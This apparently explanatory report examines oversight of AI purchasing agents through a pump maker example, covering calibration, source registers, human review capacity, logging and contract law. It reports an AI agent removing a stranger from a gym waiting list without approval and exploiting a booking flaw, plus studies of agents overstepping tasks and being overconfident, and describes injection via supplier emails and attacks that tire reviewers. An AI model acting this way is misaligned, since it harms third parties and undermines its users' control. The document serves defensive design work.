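The calculation depends on the check revealing the error. A worker can find the error by recounting the seals, but a manager who gets the same two numbers on a screen can only guess between them, so the $50 buys very little. Asking also causes delay and takes up reviewers' attention, which runs short when agents ask too often.

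The agent may also have an option besides acting and asking. If using the lower stock figure would at worst make an order arrive a week early, the agent can use that figure and request the recount afterwards.

### Why a model's confidence may not serve

The threshold is useful only if the agent's confidence is accurate. The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the model, but its answers tend to be too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Calibration was best when the researchers told the model to look for bugs in the work instead of simply judging it.

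DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. In most tests, it also got a statistic showing how accurate such predictions were.

The models needed very different levels of accuracy before they would act. GPT-5 mini handed over half its decisions at about 53% accuracy, and GPT-5 nano did so at 91%. Two other models would have handed over more than half even at 100%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

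When the researchers left out the statistic, they could infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation (66%). GPT-5 mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but in particular situations it was up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high.

Telling models the penalty for errors helped some of them, especially when combined with more reasoning. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5 mini chose correctly between acting and asking 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% of the time with this information and more reasoning. After further training, Qwen3.5-9B was right almost every time, but only when it received the accuracy statistic. Without it, the model made up accuracy figures and was right about 84% of the time. Once the accuracy is known, an ordinary program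 can do the remaining arithmetic.

These are mostly small or older models, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that complete agents were also overconfident on average, and that they rarely questioned a specialist model weaker than themselves. A purchasing agent that behaved this way might accept a poor demand forecast because it came from a forecasting tool.

#### Can a company correct the numbers?

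An agent's stated confidence can still help rank cases from more to less certain, although it needs correction before it can serve as a probability, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). The pump maker could use this ranking to decide which ten of the day's orders a buyer should look at first.

A company can correct a model's stated confidence by comparing its past confidence with its past results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of correction reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 16–27 percentage points to 0.5–3.2.

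That is a large improvement, but a threshold of 99.875% allows an error rate of only 0.125%, and even the best corrected gap is four times that. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.125%, the pump maker would need about 2,400 conflicts in a row without a mistake. With 40 orders a day and conflicts in 5% of them, that would take 1,200 working days, or nearly five years.

The correction also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. An attacker looks for cases where the model is confident and wrong, and the history may not include them. For expensive decisions, it is safer to escalate based on facts that a program can check, such as a new bank account or a mismatch between recorded and counted stock.

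### A register of sources

A workable design fixes the rule for each field in advance, so that the model does not choose it. It starts with a register that lists each field, its authoritative source, the person responsible and what to do if another source disagrees. Part of the pump maker's register might look like this:

| Field | Designated source | Owner | If another source disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
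| Supplier's bank account | Supplier record in the ERP system | Finance | Hold the payment and call the supplier on a number already on file |
| Price of a new order | Supplier's newest valid quotation on the portal | Purchasing | Ask a buyer if the price is more than 10% above the last one |
| Usual delivery time | ERP system | Purchasing | Plan with the longer time and ask the owner to correct the record |
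| Usable stock | ERP system, inspected seals only | Warehouse manager | Recount if the difference could stop production |
| Temperature rating | Test certificate | Quality department | Test a sample before ordering |

The company accepts bank account details only from the designated authoritative source, because a mistake there is expensive and genuine changes are rare. It takes the price from the newest quotation sent from the supplier's own account. It doesn't use majority votes, because it seldom has enough independent sources.

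#### Provenance on each value

The register works only if the agent's software has a record of where each value came from. A stock figure might carry the note "260 inspected seals, counted on shelf 12 on Monday at 8 a.m., entered on Wednesday" and the worker's name. The two dates keep the software from treating a late entry as a recent count. If a value is a copy, the note also names the original, so the software can count three copies as one source.

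Every step has to pass this information on. If a model summarises a delivery note and the source is lost, the program should treat the summary as untrusted.

#### Enforcement outside the model

As with permissions, a separate program should apply the register, because an email may cause the model to ignore a rule. The agent would propose paying a supplier's invoice, and the program would look up the account number itself. The model would never supply the number, so a false one in an email could not end up in the payment.

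In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) proposes a similar structure for agents that query company databases. A registry describes each source, its fields and its identifiers, and separate services control which data a user may have. The registry also translates between systems, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether two supplier numbers refer to the same company. If a name matches several records, the agent stops and asks. Ahmed's registry does not list an owner for each field or include rules for which source to use when sources conflict, so the pump maker would have to add both.

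Ahmed compared an agent that had these checks with one that turned each question directly into a database query. Both answered 21 questions about invented data:

| Measure | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes, including correct refusals | 43% | 95% |
| Violations of access rules | 7 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
| Correct answers among the questions that both chose to answer | 90% | 90% |

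The last row shows that the checks helped only by making the agent stop when it should, not by making it better at answering. This result is partly due to the design of the comparison, because the simpler agent had no way to refuse. The test was also very small and contained no attacks, so it supports the general design more than any particular figure.

#### Keeping the register correct

A register can go out of date. Ahmed lists this as an unsolved problem, since companies keep adding, renaming and retiring fields. If the pump maker moves its stock records to a new system and nobody updates the register, every agent will keep using the old system.

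The register is also a valuable target. An attacker who edits it to make the supplier's email the authoritative source for bank accounts does not need to forge a supplier record. The pump maker should require two people to approve any change to the register and should not let its agents edit it.

The rules will always leave out some fields. When sources conflict on one of these, the agent should ask a person instead of applying a default such as "newest wins". Otherwise an attacker only has to find an unlisted field to exploit the default.

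## Human approval, audit and responsibility

Even good rules for choosing between sources leave some decisions to people, who have limited time and may have only the records that led the agent to ask. Companies also have to oversee the orders an agent places without asking, and someone has to bear the loss when an order goes wrong.

### Oversight before, during and after an action

A company can have people approve an agent's action beforehand, monitor the agent while it works, or audit its actions afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes a person as "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when watching for exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting goals and reviewing overall results.

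| Oversight | Errors it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | An order with the wrong quantity, price or supplier | The approver may have the same false data as the agent |
| Monitoring during the work | A burst of orders, or repeated attempts after a refusal | A single bad order can look normal |
| Audit afterwards | A pattern across many orders, such as deliveries that are always two seals short | The money or goods may already be gone |

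Monitoring an agent requires telling bad actions from merely unusual ones. If the pump maker's agent buys three months' supply of seals in an afternoon, it may be following a hidden instruction or sensibly buying before a price rise. An automatic alert can pause the orders, but a human buyer has to find out why the agent placed them.

Approval covers only the actions an agent proposes. If the ERP system shows 400 seals when the shelf holds 260, the agent will reorder too late, and nobody receives a request to approve the missing order. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. To catch an omission, the company needs a warning that does not depend on the agent, such as a warehouse worker's report that a shelf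 is running low.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose a supplier invents a shortage and quotes $46 a seal instead of $38. The agent proposes to buy 600 seals for $27,600, an order large enough to require a human buyer's approval. If the buyer sees only the agent's summary, which describes a shortage and gives $46 as the best price, the buyer can check little beyond the arithmetic. Attaching the quotation would not help much, because it contains the same false claim. The buyer also needs the last price paid and quotations from two other suppliers.

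*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

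The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the steps seemed reasonable. The two types of summary covered different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The summaries also followed the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the researchers marked it as complete too.

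In the third study, an improved display helped people find errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. People who missed an error with the improved display were also more confident than those using the original. A better summary can save a buyer time without making the approval much safer.

### How much can people review?

If a larger manufacturer's agents place 1,200 orders a day and 4% of them go to a person for a five-minute review, the 48 reviews take 4 hours. Raising the share to 25% means 300 reviews and 25 hours of work, which is more than three full-time jobs. One person reviewing all 300 in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each.

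Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model of what happens when reviewers get tired. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle without tiring. If *C* is 25, a person reviewing 48 orders has only a 54% chance of catching a bad one at the end (1 − 0.02 × 23). Two people with 24 orders each would catch every bad order.

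Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, about two-thirds of them dangerous. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the 64% of actions selected by a risk score let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

An attacker could deliberately tire reviewers with harmless requests. In the simulation, the attacker surrounded one malicious action with 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest supplier might request dozens of trivial changes before asking for an expensive one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers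 or show them harmless-looking summaries.

These numbers come from a formula that Turan assumed without fitting it to data from real reviewers, who make mistakes even when they are fresh. The model is still a good reason to count reviewers' hours before deciding how many orders to send them.

### Over-reliance and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less scrutiny as they pile up. It is one cause of automation bias, the broader tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

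*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People whose approval was required for every action still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task.

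Another group first set a standing rule to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. This group blocked fewer excessive actions than the people who reviewed each action individually. Standing rules save work only when they decide in advance whether an action is allowed, as the pump maker's rule on supplier bank accounts does.

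Approving an action outside the task was not always a mistake. The one participants approved most often, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was harmless, and some may have welcomed it. Participants also had no real money or data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a buyer would.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an unambiguous error but passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

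Experience helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate.

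*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files outside the laboratory and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the consequences clear. The collection contains only reports of problems, so it cannot be used to estimate how often approval works.

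People may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work, rather than because they trust it, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A company encourages approval if rejecting an order means filling in a form while approving it takes one click.

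#### Would professional buyers do better?

A buyer who has ordered shaft seals for ten years might be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, because they know the task and have a reason to get it right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who knew little about the task and earned more by finishing quickly.

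The research is inconclusive. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial tasks or discuss theory, and few observe people at work. None of the experiments above involved purchase orders.

The pump maker could test how well its own buyers catch errors by adding a few fake orders with known mistakes to the review queue, and cancelling any that the buyers approve. It could also have a buyer choose a quantity and supplier before seeing the agent's proposal. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But it takes about as long as doing the job without an agent, so it suits only expensive orders or a small sample.

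### The gym-booking case

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Its user, Andrew, was fourth in line for a class and asked the agent whether he could move to the top. The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel another person's reservation. According to the agent's message, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), it tried this on the person in first place and the cancellation went through, which moved Andrew up to third.

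The agent called this a test but ran it on the live system with a real customer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The same agent had earlier used a flaw to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

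The gym's software was also at fault, because it should have checked who was cancelling. But the case also shows that being allowed to do something doesn't mean an agent can undo it. If a purchasing agent is asked whether a supplier could deliver sooner, it might place a rush order to find out. The supplier could then refuse to cancel the order, even if the ERP system had a cancel button.

Actions in purchasing differ widely in how easily a company can reverse them:

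| Action | Can the pump maker undo it? |
|---|---|
| Draft an order | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Send an order | Only if the supplier agrees, perhaps for a fee |
| Pay an invoice | Only if the bank or the recipient returns the money |
| Email a drawing to a stranger | No |

The company could make orders easier to reverse by holding each one for an hour before sending it. This would give a monitor time to stop a suspicious batch, and an hour rarely matters when delivery takes 16 days. The approval request should also show whether the company can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. A buyer can then check payments and outgoing documents most closely.

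### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies gives advice on four areas of oversight, in addition to the permissions in its procurement scenario.

The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should classify actions by their likely impact, probability and reversibility, and require approval where an error would have serious consequences. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and escalate by default.

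Companies should log which tools an agent uses, what information it retrieves, and any change to its identity or permissions. The agent should have no write access to the logs, and deleting them should require a person's approval.

**Reversibility.** Companies should be able to reverse an agent's actions and return the agent to an earlier version that worked. Restoring the agent does not cancel the orders it has already sent, so the pump maker needs a plan for both.

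**Gradual deployment.** An agent should start with limited access and gain more as it performs well. The company should test the agent continuously and use the results to decide when to expand or reduce its autonomy. The pump maker could first let the agent write only drafts, then let it order seals from one established supplier, and raise the limit to $25,000 after several months.

The guidance is expert advice and does not report tests of how well the measures work. It also gives no figure for how many approvals a person can handle, and the experiments suggest this omission is a serious limitation.

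#### Low-risk tasks and the business case

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. This seems stricter than the rest of their guidance, which covers how to supervise agents that take high-impact actions. One way to reconcile the two is to have an agent prepare a risky action and a person decide whether to carry it out. The agencies give no monetary threshold for low risk.

Other parts of government put more weight on the benefits. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency announced guidance for public bodies in June (DTA, 2026). The agency considers agents particularly useful for high-volume, rule-based work, with staff who can monitor, pause or stop them. Routine purchasing fits that description well.

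As a rough calculation, suppose a buyer needs ten minutes to place an order and costs $50 an hour. Placing 1,200 orders a day by hand takes 200 hours. If agents place them and people review 4%, the company saves 196 hours, or $9,800 a day. A total loss on one $25,000 order every two and a half days would cancel that saving. The agents therefore save money only if fewer than about one order in 3,000 ends in a loss of that size, before counting the cost of the software.

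Reviewing 25% of the orders instead of 4% would cost another $1,050 a day. This is worthwhile if it prevents one $25,000 loss every 24 working days, provided the reviewers stay alert. The business case therefore does not depend on reviewing only a few orders.

The advice is sound as a starting point, because a company does not know its agent's error rate on the first day. As a permanent rule, it would exclude much of the work that makes agents worth buying. Companies also need to judge the risk of an agent's orders as a group, for example by using cumulative spending limits.

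### What a useful log contains

An entry showing that the purchasing agent ordered 400 seals cannot explain why it did so. Running the agent again may produce a different order, and the records may have changed since. The log therefore has to capture what the agent used at the time:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources read | Supplier's quotation on the portal, and the stock record in the ERP system |
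| Versions | Quotation issued on 3 March; stock figure as of 8:05 a.m. on 9 March, with a saved copy of each |
| Rule applied | Newest valid quotation from the supplier's account, from version 12 of the source register |
| Permission used | Orders of up to $25,000 from approved suppliers |
| Action and result | 400 seals at $38, sent at 8:07 a.m. and confirmed by the supplier |
| Person answerable | The purchasing manager, and the approver if there was one |

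An auditor can use these entries to trace too high a price for the seals back to the quotation behind it, and to find every order that relied on a quotation later found to be forged.

In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in aerospace and defence, argues that logs should also preserve the agent's reasoning, so that they show whether a change to a part's tolerance rested on verified data or on an unverified update from a supplier. Recording that distinction is essential, but the model's written reasoning is weak evidence for it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations may not match how the model reached its answer. The software around the model can record which file the model opened and which rule it applied, without relying on the model's explanation.

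The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detailed logs can become so large and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. The logs also contain prices and perhaps drawings, so the company has to protect them from theft as well as tampering.

How long a company should keep records depends on how late an error can appear. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes a proposed contract clause for some US government purchases of AI that would require suppliers to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. A distorted seal may not leak until months after the pump leaves the factory, so the pump maker should keep its records of parts and settings much longer.

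An audit can also look for errors that no rule flags. If auditors check ten randomly chosen orders a day for 60 working days and find all 600 correct, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of its orders contain errors the auditors can detect. That is useful evidence for raising a spending limit, but it gives little assurance about an attacker who waits until the limit goes up.

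### Who has to honour an agent's order?

A supplier that receives an order from the pump maker's agent usually expects the company to honour it. The law in many places supports the supplier, even if no employee saw the order.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include AI agents, although its drafters mainly had simpler programs in mind.

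The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, addressed AI more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it offers lawmakers a ready text. Its main rules are:

- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- The parties can agree on how to decide whose action an automated system has carried out. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose.
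- A company cannot disown an action merely because the result was unexpected.

Under these rules, an order placed by the pump maker's agent is the pump maker's order, not the software vendor's. According to UNCITRAL's accompanying guide, the law covers systems with unpredictable output and devices that open a valve to make a delivery. The law itself does not require human oversight, but the pump maker could agree by contract with its suppliers that any order above $25,000 is valid only with a named buyer's approval.

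#### When the agent makes a mistake

An optional article of the model law protects the agent's user in some cases. The other party may not rely on the agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the pump maker's agent orders 40,000 seals, at a total price of $1.52 million, instead of 400. A supplier that has received orders for 400 seals for years should suspect an error, so it probably could not enforce the order. If the agent orders 600, the supplier has no reason to question it, and the pump maker has to pay.

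A supplier that hid an instruction in its quotation knows that the buyer did not expect the result. It might still argue that a buyer that had read the warnings about prompt injection should have expected such an attack. The buyer could answer that the general law on fraud also applies, since the model law leaves other remedies in place.

The American statute may also let a company cancel a mistaken order if it followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors in electronic messages, the other company did not, and the procedure would have caught the mistake. The pump maker could use this rule by agreeing with its suppliers that they will query any order more than twice the usual size.

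#### Decided cases

Courts have decided few cases on automated contracts, and the best-known ones do not involve purchasing agents. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had gained from them, sued. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and intended. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an agent whose developers cannot predict each order.

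In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800 and the decision does not bind other courts, but a court would probably reject the same argument from a company that blamed its AI purchasing agent.

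#### Who bears the loss?

A company that has to honour an order can sometimes recover the loss from someone else. If a supplier lied about a shortage, the pump maker may be able to recover the extra $8 a seal. If a fraudster posed as the supplier and vanished with the payment, the pump maker may have nobody to recover it from and may still owe the real supplier. A claim against the AI agent's vendor depends on the contract, which often caps the vendor's liability.

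Better contracts would remove some of this uncertainty. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for businesses, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

The person within the company who is responsible for an agent needs the authority to stop it and enough time to supervise it. A clerk with 96 seconds for each order does not have time to find a false price. The clerk therefore has little responsibility for missing one, and the manager who set the workload has more.

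### Regulation and standards

The EU AI Act requires human oversight and automatic logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It specifically mentions the danger of people relying too much on a system's output. Crowell & Moring describe high-autonomy agents as high-risk under the Act, but the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. The listed high-risk uses include hiring, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure safely. Ordering seals is not listed, so these requirements would not normally apply to the pump maker's purchasing agent, though they might apply to an agent that served as a safety component of the press.

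The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a manufacturer with such a system needs to confirm which date applies.

The US NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, its guidance was still in development in May. The firm expects the Five Eyes recommendations to influence government purchasing rules in the meantime. Until agreed standards exist, suppliers have no common way to verify which company an unfamiliar agent represents or how much it may spend. The buyer and supplier can specify both in their contract, along with a phone number to call when an order looks wrong.
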